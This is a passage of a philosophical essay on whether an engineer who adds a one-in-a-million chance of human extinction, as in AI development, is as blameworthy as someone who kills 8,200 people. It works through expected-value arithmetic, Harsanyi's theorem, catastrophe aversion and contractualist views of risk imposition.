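# Whether Expected Deaths Carry the Blame of Actual Killing

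## The argument from expected deaths to blame

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy about acts that might or might not harm people. Much of it concerns ordinary activities such as driving, flying and running chemical plants. Technologies that could kill everybody present a harder case. Suppose an engineer's work on such a technology adds a one-in-a-million chance that all 8.2 billion people alive will die. The expected number of deaths from that work is 8,200. Does the engineer therefore deserve as much blame as someone who actually killed 8,200 people?

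The figure comes from a standard calculation. The *expected deaths* of an act are the probability of each death toll it might cause, multiplied by that toll and summed over all the possibilities. Here there are only two possibilities, everyone or no one:

(1/1,000,000 × 8,200,000,000) + (999,999/1,000,000 × 0) = 8,200

"Expected" is a technical term here, and the figure of 8,200 is the average toll over an imaginary long run of gambles like the engineer's. Nobody expects 8,200 people to die from the engineer's work, and a toll of exactly 8,200 cannot happen. Risk analysts routinely use such averages. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that they often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be.

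In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculated the expected deaths from releasing GPT-5, an AI model that OpenAI was about to launch. He multiplied a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by a population of 8 billion and got 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gave the number serious weight but would not condemn the release on that ground alone, because philosophers and decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. The same arithmetic is also used to assign credit. An online forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, calls a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe a "microdoom" and equates preventing one with saving about 8,000 living people. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the most efficient charities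 pay, saving that many people would cost $40 million. If people who remove a microdoom may claim 8,000 lives saved, it looks arbitrary not to blame people who add one. Public accusations that AI executives are worse than history's mass murderers rely on much the same reasoning.

### What the one in a million measures

The probability in the engineer's case is the chance that this one contribution is *pivotal*, meaning that the catastrophe happens and would not have happened without it. The chance that the catastrophe happens at all may be vastly larger, and this is usually what AI researchers mean when they give odds of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction above 10% for the next decade.

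Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and that if it happens, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would not have happened without this engineer. The engineer's chance of being pivotal is then 10% × 1/100,000, or one in a million, which raises humanity's risk from 9.9999% to 10%. Multiplying the whole 10% by the world's population gives 820 million expected deaths, but those are attributable to the enterprise as a whole, and attributing all of them to each employee would count the same deaths many times.

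Voting has the same structure. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, defined expected utility as a sum of possible benefits and costs, each multiplied by the chance that the agent's own act will produce it. A candidate may have an even chance of winning an American presidential election, but Parfit used an estimate of one in 100 million for the chance that a single ballot decides it. The voter's sum uses the second number, and the engineer's sum likewise uses the chance that the engineer's own act will produce the outcome.

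The probability and the death toll are stipulated because the question is what such a number means morally, not how to estimate it. To keep the case simple, it is also stipulated that the engineer's work has no offsetting chance of preventing a catastrophe and that its ordinary benefits do not count.

### Three agents with the same expected deaths

We can test the comparison with killing by using three agents whose acts carry the same number of expected deaths but differ in other ways. Each agent knows that number.

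*The shooter* kills 8,200 people for certain.

*The manufacturer* sells a product that gives each of the 8.2 billion people alive an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. This is a *dispersed risk*. The number of deaths follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 8,200 and a standard deviation of about 91 (the square root of 8.2 billion × 0.000001 × 0.999999). There is about a 95% chance that between roughly 8,020 and 8,380 people die. The chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 raised to the power of 8.2 billion, which has more than 3,500 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

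*The contributor* is the engineer from the opening case, who has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. This is an *all-or-nothing risk*. The standard deviation of the number of deaths is about 8.2 million, a thousand times the average.

| | Expected deaths | Most likely result | Chance that nobody dies | Risk to each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shooter | 8,200 | exactly 8,200 deaths | none | certain death for 8,200 people, no risk for the rest |
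| Manufacturer | 8,200 | close to 8,200 deaths | effectively none | one in a million |
| Contributor | 8,200 | no deaths | 999,999 in a million | one in a million |

The shooter and the contributor differ in too many ways at once, so the manufacturer serves as an intermediate case. Moving from the shooter to the manufacturer leaves the death toll almost unchanged, but now nobody can say beforehand who will die, and each person is very likely to survive. Moving from the manufacturer to the contributor leaves each person's risk unchanged, but people now live or die together. Anyone who judges the contributor more leniently than the shooter can narrow down the reason by asking at which of these two steps the leniency comes in.

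### Before and after, act and person

Both the manufacturer and the contributor engage in *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. Such an act can be judged *ex ante*, by the prospects people faced before anyone knew how the risk would turn out, or *ex post*, by what then happened to them. The science magazine Nautilus describes two equally drunk roommates who drive home separately along similar routes. One kills a pedestrian, while the other, Riley, gets home without incident. Riley's drive was as bad as the roommate's when judged ex ante, but judged ex post it harmed nobody.

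Expected deaths are an ex ante measure. For the shooter the choice of standpoint makes no difference, and for the manufacturer it makes very little. The contributor's case is the one where it matters enormously: ex ante, 8.2 billion people each bear a small risk, and ex post there is almost always no victim to point to. (Usage varies. Contractualists, who test an act by the objections individuals could raise to a principle permitting it, often mean by "ex post" the standpoint after the *expected* result has come about, as Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, warns. Here the term always refers to what actually happens.)

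An act is *wrong* if it violates what is owed to others, and a person is *blameworthy* for it if resenting or condemning them for it is fitting. Miller (2019) gives an example in *Ignorance and Blame*. If somebody has secretly swapped my sugar for arsenic and I stir it into your tea, I have poisoned you, which is wrong, but I am not to blame. I would be to blame for the same mistake if I kept sugar and arsenic in unlabelled jars on the same shelf. According to *What is an excuse* (2018), the two judgements can differ because different normative criteria guide them.

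Blame and wrongdoing can also diverge in the other direction. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, imagines a demolition worker who blows up a building while believing there is an 80% chance that someone is inside. If a drug given to her without her knowledge had made her reckless, her act would be just as wrong, though she would probably be blameless. If she had not been drugged, and the building was empty with no prospect of anyone having been there, Lazar thinks she is blameworthy but has wronged nobody. The contributor's position is slightly different, even if the catastrophe never comes, because 8.2 billion actual people did have a prospect of dying.

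Lazar distinguishes acts that are wrong in light of all the facts (objectively), in light of the agent's evidence (evidentially) and in light of the agent's beliefs (subjectively). A view on which only actual victims counted would clear nearly every contributor, since nearly all of them have no actual victims. The comparison with the shooter therefore has to concern evidential or subjective wrongness. The same acts are wrong by both standards here, because all three agents know their numbers.

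### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) distinguishes several kinds of moral assessment, among them judgements that a state of affairs is good or bad, that an act is right or wrong, and that a person deserves praise or blame. The inference from expected deaths to blame starts with the badness of a gamble and ends with a verdict on a person, so it has to cross from one kind of assessment to another twice. Written out, it runs:

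1. A gamble with people's lives is as bad as its expected deaths. The contributor's act and the shooter's act have the same expected deaths, so they are equally bad.
2. Equally bad acts are equally wrong.
3. Equally wrong acts make their agents equally blameworthy.
4. Therefore the contributor is as blameworthy as the shooter.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one premise. Someone who gives up only premise 3 still accepts the startling claim that the contributor's act is as wrong as 8,200 killings. Someone who gives up premise 2 may still hold that people have as much reason to prevent the contributor's act as to stop the shooter. Premise 1 is enough for the microdoom arithmetic, which compares how many lives a career or a donation can be expected to save and requires no theory of wrongdoing or blame.

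Refuting the argument also doesn't show that the contributor has done little wrong, because the premises all concern equality. A contributor who deserved only a hundredth of the shooter's blame would still deserve as much as someone who murdered 82 people, if blame adds up that way at all.

**Critics of premise 1** come mostly from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Hansson objects that expected deaths are a reliable guide to actual deaths only over many events. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will in fact die each year, because random variation averages out over many accidents. This does not hold for one-off gambles. A 0.001 probability of killing 50 people carries fewer expected deaths than a 0.1 probability of killing one (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know in advance that choosing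 it will lead to fewer actual deaths. Extinction is clearly a one-off event. Defenders of the premise reply that low probability is no reason to neglect a great disaster. *Small chance of disaster* bases this position on expected utility theory. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports it with the case of a nuclear engineer, who could perhaps reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death, but not the same chance of causing a million deaths.

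One can also reject premise 1 for making the contributor's gamble look too mild. Unlike the shooter's crime, extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström reports that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected toll of 10 billion if the present population is replaced in the calculation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 possible future people on Earth. He considers that argument an impractical detour because the people now alive already have so much to lose.

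**Critics of premise 2** accept, at least for the sake of argument, that expected deaths measure how bad a gamble is, but deny that this settles how wrong it is to take the gamble. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. Sending in the only competent repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 if the repairman goes in. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may still vent the gas to spare the repairman, so as not to treat one individual unfairly and infringe his rights. On this view, it matters who bears a risk, who imposes it and whether anyone consented, and the total of expected deaths leaves out all three.

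Other critics of premise 2 look at the wrong of killing itself. Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is more seriously wrong the more likely the act was, when performed, to kill an innocent person. He leans toward counting the probability that *somebody* innocent would die rather than the probability that the particular victim would. On that version, the manufacturer would get no leniency from the low risk to each customer, because it is practically certain to kill someone. The contributor's one-in-a-million chance, however, would make the killings less seriously wrong even if the catastrophe happened.

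**Critics of premise 3** hold that two acts can be equally wrong even if one agent is more to blame. Some appeal to results. People typically feel that the roommate who killed a pedestrian is more blameworthy than Riley, although both took the same risk. Similarly, the shooter has 8,200 victims, while the contributor almost certainly has none. Others appeal to the agent's state of mind. The shooter intends people to die, while the contributor presumably hopes that nobody will. Neither can plead ignorance in this version of the case, because both know their numbers, but a real engineer might doubt the figure or never have thought about it. Philosophers who think that intending a death makes the act itself more wrong would object to premise 2 instead.

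The last group of critics points to the other people involved. The shooter acts alone, but an engineer's contribution leads to deaths only if colleagues, executives, users and perhaps an AI system also act in certain ways. These critics can accept that the contribution is pivotal and makes a difference of 8,200 expected deaths, but deny that making this difference is killing. This is usually an objection to premise 2, but critics who think that shared agency divides the blame without changing the wrong are objecting to premise 3.

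## Whether a small chance of many deaths is as bad as the expected number of deaths

According to Premise 1, a one-in-a-million chance of 8.2 billion deaths is as bad as 8,200 certain deaths. The premise concerns only how bad the two prospects are, and it combines two separable ideas. *Averaging* is the idea that a risky prospect is as bad as the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. *Proportionality* is the idea that an outcome is bad in proportion to the number of people who die. Someone can accept averaging and still think that a million deaths are more than a million times as bad as one.

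Proportionality is appealing because each additional death seems as bad as any other. Someone who dies in a disaster loses a whole life, however many others die too. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, finds it overwhelmingly plausible that curing one more person of blindness is likewise worth the same however many others have already regained their sight.

### The long run

Averaging over possible outcomes needs its own defence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds: arguments that averaging gives the best results over many decisions, and theorems that derive it from constraints on rational preference.

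Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, develops the long-run argument from cases like the following. A disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody, while another is sure to save 400. Many people would choose the sure option, although the gamble saves 500 on average. But if disease control agencies faced this choice 100 times, with independent results, and always gambled, there would be only about a 2.8% chance that they would save no more people than if they always chose the sure option. Zhao argues that anyone who is not extraordinarily averse to risk will prefer a policy of choosing the higher expected value throughout a long and varied series of decisions, and should then follow that policy in each of them.

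This gives premise 1 little support. Zhao sets aside cases of actively imposing risks on people, and requires that the risks be independent and that no single decision have far higher stakes than all the others. A gamble with everybody's life has far higher stakes than any other decision an engineer will make. Wilkinson points out that the long run favours options with a *higher* expected value but does not settle ties. A risk-averse person can keep preferring a certain benefit of 1 to an even chance of a benefit of 2, however often the choice recurs. This gap matters even more here, because premise 1 is about a tie between three agents, each with 8,200 expected deaths.

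Extinction also ends the series of gambles, so there are no separate losses to average out. If a million people independently took the contributor's gamble, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody died and a 63% chance that everybody did. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, note that such risks combine by multiplication rather than addition, because once one catastrophe has happened it matters much less whether the others happen too. The manufacturer, by contrast, creates 8.2 billion separate risks by selling the product, so the losses average out within a single act.

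### Harsanyi's theorem

A better argument for premise 1 comes from the economist John Harsanyi and does not depend on repetition. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, Harsanyi's 1955 paper on social welfare under uncertainty introduced what economists later named the Social Aggregation Theorem. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) explains that the theorem combines two requirements: society should rank risky prospects by their expected social welfare, and it should respect individuals' preferences about the prospects they face. Harsanyi proved that anybody who accepts both must measure social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities.

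Applied to deaths, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Imagine a lottery that picks 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people alive at random and kills them. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying.
2. The contributor's gamble gives each person the same chance. If people care only about their own survival, everyone is indifferent between the lottery and the gamble, so society should be indifferent too.
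3. By averaging, the gamble is one-millionth as bad as 8.2 billion deaths. The lottery always kills 8,200 people. So 8,200 deaths are one-millionth as bad as 8.2 billion.
4. If it makes no difference who the victims are, the shooter's 8,200 victims are as bad an outcome as the lottery's.

Premise 1 follows. Steps 1 to 3 work for any number of victims, so the argument derives proportionality rather than assuming it.

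The second step is open to doubt because people care who else dies. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Flying together leaves each person's odds of dying unchanged and makes it very unlikely that any of them will have to grieve for the others. The American president and vice president, however, travel separately so that the country does not lose both at once. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, but it would also destroy whatever people hope will outlast them. These concerns conflict, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

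### Fair chances and shared fates

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the requirement that society rank prospects by expected welfare. His objection concerns fairness, and a case with two people is enough to explain it. Fleurbaey compares three prospects for Ann and Bob, which can be put in terms of life and death:

| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
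| Favouring Ann | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |
| Fair coin | Ann lives, Bob dies | Bob lives, Ann dies |
| Shared fate | both live | both die |

Each prospect has one expected death, so someone who counts only expected deaths is indifferent among all three. Diamond thought the fair coin better than favouring Ann, since it gives Bob a chance. But an impartial judge regards Ann's death and Bob's death as equally bad, and the average of two equally bad outcomes is no better than either. Anyone who prefers the coin therefore has to either stop averaging outcomes or describe them more finely, so that dying after a fair chance is less bad than dying without one. *Fairness and risk attitudes*, a paper on Diamond's case, grants that some redescription of this kind is needed but leaves open whether it can be done without contradiction.

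Another economist, Peter Hammond, replied that Diamond's preference leads to inconsistent decisions. Once the coin has picked Ann, tossing it again would seem fairer than simply saving her, and the same would be true after every toss. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that a decision may depend on the past, so if Bob has already had his fair chance, he has no claim to another toss.

The shooter's act resembles favouring Ann, because it leaves 8,200 people with no chance of survival. The manufacturer's act resembles the fair coin, while under the contributor's, everyone lives or dies together. Diamond's concern implies that the manufacturer's act is less bad than the shooter's, but it does not distinguish the manufacturer's act from the contributor's, since both give everyone a one-in-a-million chance of death. Rheinberger and Treich make the general point that if only individuals' prospects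 matter, it makes no difference whether people die together or separately.

The philosopher John Broome noticed a reason to distinguish the shared fate from the fair coin. Both give Ann and Bob the same chances, but the shared fate also leaves them equal afterwards. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that favouring Ann is the worst of the three prospects and the shared fate is the best. On that ranking, the contributor's gamble is less bad than 8,200 certain deaths.

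How much less bad the contributor's gamble is than the manufacturer's act depends on how bad inequality is. Fleurbaey proposes replacing each unequal outcome with the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it. For example, survival could score 1 and death 0, with that level found by averaging the square roots of people's scores and squaring the result. If one person in a million dies, the outcome scores 0.999999², a loss of about two millionths. The contributor's gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which scores 0, and otherwise scores 1, so its average loss is one millionth. The gamble is then half as bad as the manufacturer's act. It seems odd, though, to treat extinction as less bad because it leaves no survivors who are better off than the dead.

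Fleurbaey also has a deeper objection to the step in Harsanyi's reasoning that relies on everyone's indifference. Customers are indifferent between the manufacturer's product and the contributor's gamble only because they don't know who will die of the product. An observer who knew would see that the gamble is vastly better for the about 8,200 people the product is certain to kill, and slightly worse for everybody else. An impartial judge can know that there will be such people without knowing who they are. Fleurbaey concludes that the judge should evaluate the outcomes and need not defer to preferences that rest on ignorance. If that is right, unanimous indifference doesn't settle whether the two acts are equally bad.

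### When badness is not proportional to deaths

Rheinberger and Treich define *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. *Catastrophe acceptance* is the opposite preference, and *catastrophe neutrality* is indifference. A simple way to model all three is to suppose that n deaths have disvalue n^a. A gamble with probability p of killing N people then has an average disvalue of p × N^a, and its expected deaths for certain have disvalue (pN)^a. The ratio between them is

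p × N^a / (pN)^a = p^(1−a)

The size of the population cancels out. An exponent above 1 means catastrophe aversion, and an exponent below 1 means catastrophe acceptance. For a probability of one in a million:

| Exponent a | Disvalue of the gamble compared with 8,200 certain deaths | Certain deaths that would be equally bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | about one sixteenth | about 260 |
| 1 | equal | 8,200 |
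| 1.2 | about 16 times | 82,000 |

The manufacturer's act stays almost exactly as bad as 8,200 certain deaths at each of these exponents, because its death toll hardly varies. A catastrophe-averse person therefore considers the contributor's act worse than the manufacturer's, while a catastrophe-accepting person considers it better.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for catastrophe aversion with a similar example, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would prioritize the first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. This is plausible if the extra harm comes from what survivors suffer when their society collapses.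 It is less clear that the reasoning applies to extinction, which leaves no survivors.

Without a further harm of this kind, an exponent other than 1 has strange consequences. With an exponent of 1.2, the last of 8.2 billion deaths adds about 115 times as much disvalue as the first, while with an exponent of 0.8 it adds less than a hundredth as much. In both cases the importance of one person's death depends on how many other people have died, contrary to the simple idea behind proportionality.

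Survey responses tend to show catastrophe acceptance. In one survey that Rheinberger and Treich review, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. In another, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing the frequency of single-death accidents to reducing that of accidents killing 300, even though this saved fewer lives on average. A study of road accidents estimated an exponent of 0.84, which would make the contributor's gamble about a ninth as bad as 8,200 certain deaths.

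These answers support few conclusions about extinction because most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 people, and small changes of wording can reverse the results. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people may be unable to feel the difference between one large death toll and a larger one. If so, the low exponents reflect a limit of human emotion and are poor evidence about how bad the deaths would be.

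One can also be cautious about catastrophes while counting every death equally. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which Wilkinson explains, keeps the values of outcomes fixed but weights their probabilities differently. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. One function that Buchak considers reasonable squares the probability. In the contributor's gamble, the worst outcome is that nobody survives, and the probability that all 8.2 billion people survive is 0.999999. Squaring that probability gives the gamble a value of 8.2 billion × 0.999999² survivors, about 16,400 short of the full population. The gamble is then about twice as bad as 8,200 certain deaths. The illustration of Fleurbaey's criterion also gave a factor of two, but in the opposite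 direction.

### Keeney's conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophe

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that two attractive aims, risk equity and catastrophe avoidance, are incompatible if the badness of a prospect depends only on how many people might die. *Risk equity* is a preference for spreading a fixed total of risk more evenly across people. Fleurbaey's two-person version of the proof shows why the aims conflict. Let f(n) be the badness of n deaths, with f(0) = 0.

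1. If Bob is certain to die and Ann is certain to live, the badness is f(1).
2. If each independently has a 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The average badness is ½f(1) + ¼f(2).
3. Risk equity favours the even spread, so ½f(1) + ¼f(2) must be less than f(1). It follows that f(2) is less than 2f(1).
4. If a single coin toss decides whether both die or neither does, the average badness is ½f(2). By the previous step, this is less than f(1).

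Someone who prefers the even spread must therefore rate a 50% chance of two deaths as less bad than one certain death, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophe must rate it as worse. In the model with exponents, a must be below 1 for risk equity and above 1 for catastrophe avoidance. So someone who follows Keeney's reasoning must rank the contributor's gamble as less bad than the manufacturer's act if they put equity first, and as worse if they put avoiding catastrophe first.

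Equity favours the contributor only indirectly here, since the manufacturer spreads risk just as evenly. The preference arises only because Keeney's framework must express any concern for fairness through the number of deaths. Someone who agrees with Diamond that fair chances matter in themselves can prefer the even spread in step 3 without accepting step 4. Keeney also assumed that individuals' risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Treich, Bernard and Rheinberger (2018) say that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to correlated risks.

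The experiments on this conflict have produced opposite results. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), 100 of 118 respondents would sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100 rather than expose each member to an independent 1% risk of death, though the expected toll was the same. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

The same researchers, L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all of it to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with 15%. Either way, ten deaths are expected. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. This technically counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable, but only slightly, with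 a standard deviation of 3 deaths instead of about 2.96. The respondents' choices also matched their judgements of which option was fairer almost perfectly, so they were probably thinking about fairness rather than the chance of a large toll.

### Forty-five for certain or a chance of fifty

Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* describes a rescue case that removes unequal chances from the comparison. A captain finds 50 people in a storm and can either rescue exactly 45, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Both options save 45 people on average and give each person a 90% chance of survival. They differ only in whether people live or die together, which is also the difference between the manufacturer and the contributor.

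Yeo distinguishes three positions on what the captain should do:

- **Moral risk aversion** requires the sure rescue. One reason is that the captain doesn't know how the people feel about risk and should err on the side of caution. Another is a duty to guard against the worst outcome, in which all 50 die.
- **Moral risk seeking** requires the attempt to save everyone. The philosopher Frances Kamm has suggested a rationale based on solidarity, on which it can be better to give the whole group a significant chance than to save only some of its members.
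- **Moral risk neutrality** permits either. It follows from averaging together with proportionality.

Yeo put the case to some participants and gave others a version in which toxic gas threatens 50 factory workers. About half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable responses. Risk aversion was the least popular answer in both versions, though the differences between the three answers were not statistically significant. Answers did not change detectably when the chance of saving everyone fell from 90% to 10%, but Yeo warns that they might change for much smaller probabilities of very large outcomes.

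That warning matters because an attitude to risk that barely affects the assessment of an ordinary rescue can dominate the assessment of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The attempted rescue carries a 10% chance of 50 deaths, while the sure rescue carries five certain deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, the formula makes the attempted rescue only about 1.6 times as bad, a difference many people would find hard to notice. The same exponent makes the contributor's gamble 16 times as bad as 8,200 certain deaths. Intuitions about the rescue therefore give little guidance on which exponent is right.

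### A bad prospect without a wrongdoer

These comparisons count only the deaths of people now alive. They leave out the loss of future generations because the original comparison is between expected deaths and actual killings, and people who never come to exist are not killed.

Within that limit, premise 1 is reasonable, and Harsanyi's theorem supports it, but it has not been proven. Some of the main objections imply that the gamble is worse than its expected number of deaths, and others that it is less bad, but none is a compelling reason to treat it as negligible. Even with an exponent of 0.8, the gamble is as bad as about 260 certain deaths.

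Even if the premise is exactly right, the badness of the contributor's gamble does not by itself show that the contributor did wrong. On that premise, an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be as bad a prospect as 8,200 certain deaths, and governments would have as much reason to spend money on deflecting it as on saving 8,200 people, yet the asteroid would wrong nobody and nobody would be to blame. A case against the contributor also has to show that the people at risk have a complaint against the act, or that the wrong of killing can itself be multiplied by a probability.

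## Whose objection counts, before or after the outcome is known

People may have a complaint against someone who endangers them, but not against an asteroid. Contractualism is a moral theory built on such complaints. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. People may object only to what the principle would do to them personally, and Scanlon compares individual complaints with each other instead of adding them up. He imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks his rescuers must do this however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour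 of severe pain.

Refusing to add up different people's complaints is a problem for premise 2, the claim that equally bad acts are equally wrong. The contributor's 8,200 expected deaths are the sum of 8.2 billion small chances of death, and no individual has a complaint of that size. The size of each person's complaint depends on whether the outcome is known. Before it is known, each person can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but someone who knew they were going to die could object to being killed.

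*Ex ante contractualists* count people's complaints about their prospects, while *ex post contractualists* count the complaints people will have about the outcome. Agents must choose before they know the outcome, so an ex post contractualist has to anticipate those later complaints, which is difficult when there may not be any. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later gave it up.

### Three vaccines for a million children

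Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. There are three candidates:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine doesn't work.
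- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, who have an unusual genotype. Everyone knows which children these are.

About 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 and exactly 1,000 under Vaccine 3, but Frick judges the two differently. Under Vaccine 3, 1,000 children can object to certain death. Their complaint is stronger than any child's complaint against the paralysed leg that Vaccine 1 causes, so Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. But a complaint against a risk weakens as the harm becomes less likely. Each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is at most a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and therefore weaker than a complaint against a paralysed leg, so Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1.

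The main argument for this view considers one child at a time. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. For a child called Ann, Vaccine 1 has an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whoever chooses Vaccine 2 can then tell every family, including those whose children die, that it was the best option for their own child as far as anyone knew. The argument relies on the *ex ante Pareto principle*, under which one should choose an option that has a higher expected value for every person than any other option.

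The principle allows a small benefit to everyone to justify a small risk to everyone, whatever the total death toll. For a person with 50 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate death takes away about 26 minutes of expected life. If the manufacturer's product were worth more than that to each of 8.2 billion users, selling it would be in everybody's interest before the outcome is known, even though it would kill about 8,200 of them.

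Scanlon worried that such reasoning would also justify a lottery that picked a few people for painful and dangerous medical experiments, since everyone could expect to gain from the research. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Frick answers that every stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person at the time. Once the experimenters have an unwilling subject in front of them, that person faces certain harm, and the fairness of the draw does not answer their complaint.

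The same test rules out a step in the Harsanyi-style argument for premise 1 if that argument is used to show wrongness. The argument treated the contributor's gamble as equivalent to a lottery that picks 8,200 people at random and kills them. In both cases everyone starts with the same one-in-a-million chance of death, but whoever runs the lottery must eventually kill people who no longer have any chance of survival. The shooter's victims would have just as strong a complaint if the shooter had first drawn their names from a hat.

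### Hidden victims and hidden sums

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes permissibility depend too much on ignorance. Suppose doctors have tested the million children and identified the 1,000 for whom Vaccine 3 is useless, but a computer failure then destroys the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. The argument about Ann therefore applies, and Vaccine 3 becomes permissible. Yet the same 1,000 children will die, and it is hard to see why losing the list should make that acceptable.

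In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would leave their occupants slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her, since nobody else would lose nearly as much. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. If life with the disfigurement scores 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view requires you to let the person in the ordinary box die.

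That verdict depends on the number of hostages. Death costs one person 10 points and disfigurement costs each of the others half a point, so the killing is in everyone's interest ex ante once there are more than 20 others. But adding hostages doesn't make any one hostage's injury worse. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view brings back the adding up of different people's harms that contractualists set out to avoid. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related difficulty, arguing that the principle's usual definition is incomplete and that one way of completing it makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism, though the paper favours another.

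In other cases the ex ante view seems to give numbers too little weight. Frick imagines a trapped miner who will die unless a mine spends all its available money on rescuing him. The money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. The ex ante view requires the rescue, because the trapped miner can object to almost certain death, while each of the others can object only to two percentage points of extra risk. It would still require the rescue if there were a million other miners, even though about 20,000 more of them would be expected to die. Frick concedes that the view goes too far when the numbers are large, and that the overall loss of life must then count as well.

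Critics accuse the same view both of counting numbers and of ignoring them because its verdicts depend on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Each hostage could gain or lose from either choice, so the option that is best for each of them ex ante also has the highest total score. Fried (2012) argues more generally in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that when risks and benefits are evenly spread, people who judge principles by their own prospects will choose roughly the ones that maximize total wellbeing. The trapped miner's interests, by contrast, conflict with the others' from the start, so one strong complaint defeats any number of weak ones.

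### A leg in Florida and a life in California

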